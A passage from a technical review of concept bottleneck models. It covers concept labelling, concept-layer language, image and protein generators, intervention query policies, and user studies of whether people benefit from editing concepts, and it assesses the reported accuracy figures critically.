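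M-CBM deals with the problem most directly, by labelling images again and training new units. On test images, the new units matched GPT-4.1's labels with an average AUC of 0.90 for the birds, 0.81 for skin lesions and 0.89 for ImageNet. But when a unit is active on many images, De Santis and colleagues use only those with the strongest activations as active examples, and all their inactive examples have an activation of exactly zero. The examples therefore leave out most of the weak responses that the objection is about. GPT-4.1 supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the AUC doesn't measure how accurate those labels are. Some concept names refer to skin tone, probably because the highlighting in step 2 misled GPT-4.1.

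*AnyBottle* names its concepts with MAIA, an automated agent that can create or edit images to check, for example, whether a unit responds to a color or a shape. This is affordable for a few dozen units but would be too expensive for thousands. The paper recommends that a person also check the names, but leaves verifying them to future work.

It does test the objection on text. One language model describes a concept from the documents that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict how strongly other documents will activate it. The correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.47 for news articles and 0.53 for sentences from biomedical abstracts. Squaring these figures gives 0.22 and 0.28, so the descriptions accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in activation.

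## 2024 to 2026: concept layers in language models and generators

The classifiers described so far choose from a fixed set of answers, such as 200 bird species. A language model writing a restaurant review chooses hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), each from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. The concepts "restaurant" and "negative" narrow these choices, but they don't specify details such as a complaint about cold lobster.

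Some information therefore has to bypass the named concepts. Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design*, consider this unavoidable, because a generator restricted to a fixed list of concepts would lose too much performance. As with a residual predictor, changing a concept's score may have no effect if the unnamed part contains the same information.

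### Classifying text

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built one kind of model for classifying text and another for writing it. The classifier needs no unnamed part. Its training has five steps:

1. Ask ChatGPT for concepts that fit each class. This gave between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset.
2. Score every training text x on every concept c with a sentence encoder E, which turns both into vectors. The score is the dot product E(c) · E(x).
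3. Set a score to zero if it is negative, or if ChatGPT wrote the concept for a class other than the text's own.
4. Train a concept layer on top of a pretrained language model to reproduce these scores, using the cubed cosine similarity from Label-free CBM. The language model keeps learning during this step, whereas Label-free CBM freezes its backbone.
5. Set the layer's negative outputs to zero and train a sparse final layer from concepts to classes.

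Scoring 560,000 texts with a sentence encoder took about 1.6 hours, while a chat model with 8 billion parameters needed 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the language model RoBERTa as the backbone.

| | Film reviews (SST2) | Yelp reviews | News (AG News) | Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Black-box baseline | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
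| Concept model | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Concept model without step 3 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |

Step 3 closes nearly all of the accuracy gap, but it uses the class label, much as VLG-CBM's detector did. Even if a negative review praises the food, its training target for "amazing flavors" is zero. As with the voted bird labels, the concept layer can do well by recognizing the class first. The higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concept scores describe the text.

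Sun and colleagues also deleted the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model, and its answer changed from negative to positive on 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model found clear signs of overpricing in 2,162 of them, or 79%. Unless that model missed signs of overpricing in the other 564, the "overpriced" unit had also been responding to other complaints.

### Writing text

For text generation, Sun and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The model's hidden state, the vector that summarizes the text so far, feeds two parallel layers, one whose units are named concepts and one whose units are unnamed. A final linear layer combines their outputs and scores every possible next token. One loss trains the named units to detect their concepts, another trains the whole model to predict the next token, and a penalty keeps the weights from concepts to tokens sparse.

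None of this stops the unnamed layer from learning the concepts as well. Sun and colleagues therefore added a linear classifier that tries to guess the concept from the unnamed layer's output. While the classifier learns to guess correctly, the unnamed layer learns to make its guesses as uncertain as possible, by minimizing

L = Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to concept k. With four news topics, L is 0 when the classifier is certain and about −1.39 when it gives each topic 25%. After training, they discard the classifier. A linear classifier is a sensible opponent here because the final layer is linear too, and can make little direct use of information that a linear classifier can't find.

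To test steering, they set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, and had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt. Another classifier then judged whether the text belonged to the chosen class. Perplexity measures how poorly a second language model predicts the generated text, so lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

| | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News | Encyclopedia entries |
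|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering success, full training | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Steering success, no adversarial classifier | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Success expected by chance | 50% | 50% | 25% | 7% |
| Perplexity, concept model | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity, black-box baseline | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

The adversarial classifier made a large difference on every dataset. The named units also recognized a text's concept with accuracy at most 0.6 points below that of a Llama 3 model fine-tuned for the task. The writing does seem to suffer, since perplexity was higher than the baseline's on three of the four datasets and about twice as high on Yelp reviews. Sun and colleagues consider such differences harmless because text that lacks fluency can reach a perplexity of around 500.

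The concepts in these tests were the datasets' classes, so each model had between 2 and 14. Switching between four news topics is much easier than steering with hundreds of fine-grained concepts. In another trial, a chatbot had one unit for harmless answers and one for toxic answers, so users could make its answers either safer or more toxic, and the answers matched the user's setting 91% of the time.

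### Images and proteins

In 2024, Ismail and other researchers presented concept bottleneck generative models, which applied the split between named and unnamed parts to image generation. An extra loss pushes the two parts towards being orthogonal, so that they encode different information. A user can then change a named concept to control what the model generates. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation and works on already trained generators, which turn random numbers into images. The method splits the generator at an intermediate layer and inserts a small autoencoder that predicts concepts such as "smiling".

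Ismail and colleagues' protein model fills in missing amino acids in a sequence. It has 718 concepts, and its largest version has 3 billion parameters. Proteins suit the method unusually well because software can calculate many of the concepts, such as molecular weight, directly from the sequence. Labeling these concepts takes almost no effort and doesn't depend on crowd workers' judgment or CLIP scores.

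To change a property, the researchers hide the 5% of a protein's amino acids that most affect it, set the concept to a new value, and let the model fill in the hidden amino acids. Averaged over 14 properties, this changed the property about three times as much as two comparable models that receive the desired properties as tags in their input. One of those models was at a disadvantage because its hidden amino acids were chosen at random, but the other used a selection method similar to the researchers'. The researchers calculated the properties of the new sequences on a computer and did not make the proteins.

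The weights of the final layer also help predict whether changing a concept will affect the generated proteins. "Aromaticity" has high weights for the three aromatic amino acids. When Ismail and colleagues deliberately trained a model badly on this concept, its weights were close to zero, and changing the concept had no effect on the proteins.

### Concept layers on both of CLIP's encoders

An image search has no fixed set of answers either, since users can type whatever they like. The model in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* handles this without an unnamed part. It replaces the usual label predictor with a second concept layer, so that one layer scores the image on a list of concepts and the other scores the text on the same list. With negative scores set to zero, let I and T be the two lists of scores. The match between image and text is

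Σ (the n largest products I_c T_c) / (‖I‖ ‖T‖),

multiplied by a learned constant. A concept counts only if both the image and the text score above zero on it.

The leading concepts for the text query "crane" included "heavy equipment" and "forklift". When the query specified the animal, "wildlife" and "wild animals" appeared instead, and the model found a picture of the bird. However, "lobster" was the third most important concept for that match.

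The table compares the model's average results with ordinary CLIP's. The retrieval figure is how often the right item is among the top 1, 5 or 10 results, averaged over the three cutoffs and two datasets.

| | CLIP | Concept model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, trained on each dataset | 89.5% | 85.5% | 3.9 |
| Classification, no training on the dataset | 79.1% | 69.2% | 9.8 |
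| Finding the image for a text | 68.8% | 66.3% | 2.5 |
| Finding the text for an image | 84.0% | 74.8% | 9.2 |

The concept model comes within five points of CLIP on two of the four tasks. Its worst result is on classifying bird species without training on the bird dataset, where it reaches 36.3% and CLIP reaches 62.3%. It used SpLiCE's general vocabulary in that test, which probably contains too few of the details that distinguish bird species.

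The paper's main reported improvement over earlier CBMs, 23 points, is relative to the average of four models at an NEC of 5. That average includes Yan's method, which the NEC limit puts at a disadvantage. The improvement over the best of the four, VLG-CBM, is 2.5 points and comes almost entirely from ImageNet. VLG-CBM is slightly better on birds. The new model's image labels depend on the photograph's class, as VLG-CBM's do.

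*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a single model that takes both text and images as input and predicts concepts from them for a classification task.

### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

In February 2026, Guide Labs released an 8-billion-parameter language model trained with a concept layer from the start. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) puts the training data at 1.35 trillion tokens. The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in June.

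Training such a layer requires concept labels for about 11 billion short passages. The team first had a language model tag 44 million passages, producing 14 million different tags. They grouped these into 80,000 clusters, dropped the incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates. The resulting concepts, together with some labels for tone and other attributes, came to 33,732. The team then trained a smaller model to label the remaining text. On unseen passages, a language model rated these labels 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present, so many of the labels describe the passage only loosely.

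Each label covers a whole passage, but the concept layer scores single tokens. To compare the two, training combines the token scores kₜ into the probability that the concept occurs at least once,

1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ).

Two tokens with scores of 0.5, for example, give 0.75.

The concept module splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, and û is a similar sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts. The remainder, ε, is whatever these two leave out. Because the final layer is linear, each part's contribution to the score of every possible next token can be calculated exactly.

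The module in Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* splits the hidden state into three parts that, by the definition of ε, always add up to the original. In ordinary use, the model therefore makes the same predictions as it would without the split. This is less strict than the paper's claim that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The concepts matter only because training randomly drops ε, at a rate of 30% in the later stages, and penalizes overlap between the named and unnamed concepts.

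*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports a "concept contribution" of 0.876 for the base model, which is the share of the token scores, ignoring signs, that comes from k̂ and û together. Because this share includes the unnamed concepts, it doesn't measure how much of a prediction depends on named ones. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts, measured by their dependence, also grew from 1.55 to 2.86 when the team trained the model to follow instructions.

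A user steers the model by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers, which is a broader change than replacing one concept score. The first version often failed to respond, especially for less common concepts. The team added short training phases that reward the model for activating the added concept and for using words associated with it. The table shows average ratings from a language model for 72 concepts, on a scale from 0 to 2.

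| | Concept present | Text quality | Harmonic mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| First version, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| First version, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expresses the concept more strongly than prompting but produces worse text, and the two methods perform about equally overall. Prompting results are available only for the first version, and prompting might also work better after the further training.

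The team did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without the concept module, so they did not directly measure how much the module reduced performance at that size. They trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. On seven benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.6%, compared with 57.8% for six older open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap was wider after instruction training, when the model averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five such models.

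## 2022 to 2026: whether the concepts help people decide and correct

A concept layer often lowers a model's accuracy somewhat, but it lets a person read the concepts and correct them. In the 2020 experiments, however, an oracle supplied the corrections. Most later work kept the oracle and tried to gain more from each correction. The few studies that used people instead found much smaller gains.

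### Choosing which concept to ask about

Koh and colleagues queried concepts in a fixed order on the x-rays and in random order on the birds. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the order depend on the image. Their policy gives each concept i that nobody has answered yet the score

α H(pᵢ) + β | E_v[ P(k | cᵢ = v) ] − P(k) | − γ qᵢ.

The first term is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability, which is highest at 0.5. The second compares the current probability of k, the label the model ranks first, with its average probability after an answer v, weighted by how likely each answer is. The last term, qᵢ, is the cost of asking. The system asks about the concept with the highest score, enters the answer and recomputes the scores. The weights α, β and γ are tuned on validation images.

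The second term can miss an important question, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose "crest" has a probability of 0.5, "cardinal" also has a probability of 0.5, and the answer would move "cardinal" to either 0.9 or 0.1. The average is still 0.5, so the term is zero, although the answer would nearly settle the species. A criterion that Shin and colleagues tested avoids this by measuring the change for each answer separately:

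pᵢ D(ŷ_yes ‖ ŷ) + (1 − pᵢ) D(ŷ_no ‖ ŷ).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is never negative. In the example, the score is 0.37.

Asking about the most uncertain concepts first is a simple rule that saves many queries. To halve the species error on the bird dataset, Shin and colleagues had to correct only 12 concepts in this order, compared with 43 in random order. When each query covered a whole group of concepts, such as all the wing colors, they needed 7 of the 28 groups instead of 11. The saving falls from 72% to 36%, but the second figure is more realistic because a person would be asked for the wing color, not for 15 separate answers about it.

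Chauhan and colleagues report a gain from five queries of 5 to 10% over competing methods in their abstract, and of 20 to 25% over any fixed order in their results section. For chest x-rays, they also tried unequal costs, with 1 for a finding that anyone can see and 10 for one that needs a radiologist. Including these costs in the score gave better predictions for the same total cost.

Their own examples show why such savings may not carry over to people. For one bird, the policy selected the color under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. Only the oracle could supply these values, because it had a list for the species. A policy that selects uncertain concepts will tend to pick the parts that are hardest to see.

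Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose a combination of up to three concepts to check at each step. They train small decision trees to imitate the label predictor, then check the combinations whose contributions differ most between classes. On birds with shifted backgrounds, the tree-based predictor took seven steps to reach the accuracy that a linear predictor reached after 30. Seven steps can still require checking 21 concepts, and before any correction the trees were about four points less accurate.

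A policy can also reach the right label while relying on at least one wrongly predicted concept. *ReCAP* (2026) reports that this happened in 27.07% of correct diagnoses with the strongest earlier policy, averaged over five datasets. Its own policy reduced this to 9.6%.

### Letting one correction update related concepts

If a user tells an ordinary CBM that a bird's main color is yellow, its score for "yellow crown" stays the same. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the second score follow the first, using the covariance update that Hoffmann and colleagues later added to finished CBMs. With μ for a concept's mean logit and Σ for the covariance matrix, both predicted separately for each photograph, correcting concept 1 changes the mean of concept 2 to

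μ₂ + (Σ₂₁ / Σ₁₁)(η₁ − μ₁),

where η₁ is the corrected logit of concept 1.

The size of the correction now matters because it also determines how far the other concepts move. The percentile rule of 2020 could move those concepts the wrong way if the predicted logit was already more extreme than the percentile. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead move the logit towards the user's answer as far as a 99% confidence region allows. For a single concept, this limit is 2.58 standard deviations from the logit's mean.

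In an invented example, a model is shown a yellow warbler and predicts a mean logit of −1 for "yellow main color" and −0.5 for "yellow crown", with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The probabilities at these means are 0.27 and 0.38, so the model predicts that both concepts are probably absent. A user then answers "yes" for the main color.

- The corrected logit is −1 + 2.58 = 1.58. It serves only to update the other concepts, since the label predictor receives a plain 1 for the main color.
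- The crown's mean logit becomes −0.5 + 0.8 × 2.58 = 1.56, a probability of 0.83.

One answer corrected two concepts, but a wrong answer would have spread the same way. Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that users' corrections are not always right.

On the bird images, the stochastic model was slightly more accurate than a hard CBM before any correction (69.9% against 67.7%), and its accuracy rose faster with the first few corrections. The sequential method of Havasi and colleagues took 15 times as long at test time and matched the stochastic model's accuracy only when nearly all the concepts had been corrected. The stochastic model also did well on CIFAR-10, but the simulated corrections there used concept values supplied by CLIP.

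After only a few corrections, the post-hoc module of Hoffmann and colleagues helped less than a stochastic model trained from scratch. Training the module on randomly corrected examples improved its average accuracy over a series of corrections by only 0.2 points, but took nearly four hours instead of 12 minutes. Users can switch the module off to get the original predictions back, which Hoffmann and colleagues suggest would help where a regulator has already approved the original model.

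### Corrections that do harm

How much perfect correction helps depends on the task. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), replacing every wrong concept prediction with the true value raised the AUC for diagnosis by 0.139 for lung nodules, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.011 for masses. This test assumes that someone already knows which predictions are wrong.

Some correct changes even make the answer worse, and researchers have designed training methods to prevent this. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, argue that the usual way of judging these methods is misleading. They define harm H as the average increase in the label loss after a correction, counting decreases as zero, and useful gain G as the average decrease, counting increases as zero. Then

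loss after correction = loss before correction + H − G.

If one correction raises the loss by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.6, the average harm H is 0.1 and the average gain G is 0.3, so the loss falls by 0.2 on average. A model that responds half as strongly to the same corrections causes half the harm, but its loss falls by only 0.1 on average.

This happened on three sets of breast ultrasound images. Training against the worst possible correction reduced harm, but in all 21 comparisons it reduced the useful gain by more. Harm can also fall because a model's predictions are worse before correction, which leaves less for corrections to spoil. On the bird images, penalizing harm reduced it for all 80 concept lists tested. It also raised the loss for every list, almost entirely because the predictions were worse before correction.

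### What people did with the concepts

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a CBM to 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten skin images and could change any of 22 concepts with a slider. Seven doctors did so, and their average accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 78.0% for the other five. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

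In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice. Of the 52 who had sliders, 23 used them, and accuracy did not improve significantly. In both studies, people's changes mostly made the concept values more accurate without improving the model's answers, except with a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models weight concepts differently from people. With so few participants, though, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

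There were also signs that the doctors relied too much on the model. On images where they edited no concepts, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images. Where they edited concepts, they agreed with its first answer 65.6% of the time. The lower agreement is weak evidence that editing makes people more critical, because the doctors probably edited concepts when they already doubted the diagnosis.

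In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 705 people recruited online. In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts that were partly a matter of opinion, such as "time pressure". In the second, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, using visible features such as "striped chest". The researchers checked by hand that every concept was visible and correctly labeled in each photograph.

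Both models used six concepts. Each participant classified ten items without learning whether the answers were right, and the model was right on eight of them. Participants had one of four kinds of support, one of which let them switch a concept on or off and see the model's answer change.

| Support | Emails: people's accuracy | Sparrows: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
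| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On the emails, all three kinds of support helped, and the differences between them were not significant. On the sparrows, only people who saw the concepts did significantly better than those without support, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw just the model's answer. Letting people edit the concepts, rather than only see them, added at most one point.

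The concepts affected reliance differently in the two tasks. When the model was wrong about an email, people were right 68% of the time if they saw fixed concepts and 55% if they saw only the model's answer, which suggests that the concepts helped them notice mistakes. On the sparrows, the significant gains came when the model was right. People classified those photographs correctly 74% of the time without support, 85% with the model's answer and about 90% with concepts.

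About a third of the people with editable concepts never changed one. Excluding these people raises the group's accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for the model's answer alone (p = 0.049), but does not change the result on the emails. The sparrow result needs caution because people who chose to edit may have been more careful, and the researchers could not remove equally passive people from the other groups. Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection should then have raised accuracy on the emails too. That is fair, but being careful may help more on an unfamiliar task.

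They also attribute the rise to 86% mainly to better resistance to the model's errors. Accuracy rose from 60% to 65% when the model was wrong and from 89% to 91% when it was right. But the model was right four times as often as it was wrong, so by these rounded figures the smaller improvement contributed more to the overall rise.

People with editable concepts were more confident about the sparrows than people without support, but not about the emails. In both studies, those who edited concepts rated the model lower than the label-only group did on whether it was better than a human novice. The groups did not differ significantly on the other trust questions.

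The sparrow study also lost 38% of its participants, mostly because they failed attention checks, and two thirds of those failures were in the group without support. If the people who remained in that group were unusually attentive, the study may understate how much the model helped.

### Robots and Sudoku boards

In studies with people, it is hard to tell a bad model from a bad list of concepts. *Measuring What Matters* describes artificial tasks in which researchers know the exact rule behind each label. In the decision-support task, a model sorts pictures of robots into two types by the shape or presence of their body parts. The training pictures include only six of the ten kinds of foot that appear in the test pictures.

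The table shows accuracy in percent. The model is an ordinary CBM except in the last three rows, which use a Label-free CBM and where machines chose the concepts, labeled them, or both. The "80% expert" is a simulated person who judges each concept correctly 80% of the time. The black-box baseline reaches 88%.

| Concept list | No correction | 80% expert, up to one concept | 80% expert, all concepts | Perfect correction, all concepts |
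|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the true rule | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Concepts people would list from the training pictures | 77.6 | 81.8 | 80.5 | 85.7 |
| The same list, labeled by CLIP | 71.9 | 57.6 | 52.3 | 53.6 |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7 | 61.9 | 55.4 | 64.1 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2 | 68.3 | 58.7 | 68.4 |

With the right concepts and perfect corrections, the CBM beats the baseline by about four points. With the expert who is right 80% of the time, it roughly matches the baseline after one correction and then gets worse. The expert's mistakes start to outweigh the benefit of further corrections, so a system for fallible users needs to stop requesting them early.

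The failure in the second row comes from the data. Two in five test robots have a foot shape that is missing from the concept list. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model is right on only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the others. Three other designs, including concept embedding models, also failed to beat the baseline with this list. The embeddings contained the missing foot shape, but in a form that a model trained on the familiar feet could not use.

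In the last three rows, replacing predicted concept values with true ones lowers the model's accuracy. To find out why, the researchers "corrected" each model with its own predictions, rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change the model's answer about any concept, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on leakage in the exact scores, which any correction removes.

Two interveners with the same overall accuracy can also differ greatly in how much their corrections help. A language model that labeled about 80% of the concepts correctly achieved only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the simulated expert achieved 42%. Most of the language model's errors were about the robots' knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

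The task for automation is to check whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. Its 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. The model decides a board only when it is confident enough to reach 99% accuracy, and passes the rest to a person. The benchmark measures

work saved = share of boards decided − average share of concepts a person checks.

On sharp images, the ordinary CBM decided 79.8% of boards without help, while the black-box baseline decided 2.6%. When a person checked up to three concepts on each deferred board, the CBM decided 84.0% and saved 81.9% of the work. When the person checked all 27 concepts, it decided 88.5% but saved only 74.5% of the work. These changes are small compared with the variation between training runs.

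The task suits a CBM unusually well because the concepts determine the label exactly. The CBM also learned from 27 extra labels per board that the baseline never received. But small errors accumulate over a long list of concepts. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of boards have at least one error; at 3%, 56% do. On blurry images, where the concept predictions were a few points less accurate, the work saved without help fell from 79.8% to 58.8%.

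### Why people gain less than the simulations

The simulations measure the model's accuracy after a correction, while Bogani and colleagues measure the accuracy of the person's final decision, which can be right even if the model is wrong. Still, editable concepts raised their participants' accuracy by at most one point over fixed ones, whereas perfect corrections raised the robot model's accuracy by 7.5 points.

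Much of the gap probably comes from how people correct concepts. An oracle fixes every wrong concept it is asked about and leaves the right ones alone. The participants changed 33% of the wrong sparrow concepts and 5% of the right ones. If one of six concepts is wrong, this would average 0.33 repairs and 0.25 new errors per photograph. For the emails, the rates were 22% and 9%, which would average 0.22 repairs and 0.45 new errors. Some of these changes may have been experiments to see how the model would react, but at these rates editing would hardly improve the concept values for sparrows and would worsen those for emails.

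People may also be unsure of the right value. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) criticizes earlier work for assuming people are always certain and correct. It introduces new labels that record how sure annotators were about the bird photographs, and finds that training on uncertain labels may help models handle uncertain corrections.

Time and attention also limit how many concepts people can check. Bogani and colleagues used six concepts to keep the task manageable, whereas the usual bird model has 112. At the 0.7 seconds per concept that Shin and colleagues estimated for annotators, checking all 112 would take about 78 seconds per photograph. Query policies and learned covariances could reduce that effort, but neither Furby and colleagues nor Bogani and colleagues gave their participants a model with either.

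For now, accepting lower accuracy in exchange for concepts is most justified where people find the task hard, can easily judge the concepts and are willing to check them. The 2022 pruning study suggests a use that requires less work from each user, since removing a misleading concept once can improve all of a model's later predictions.
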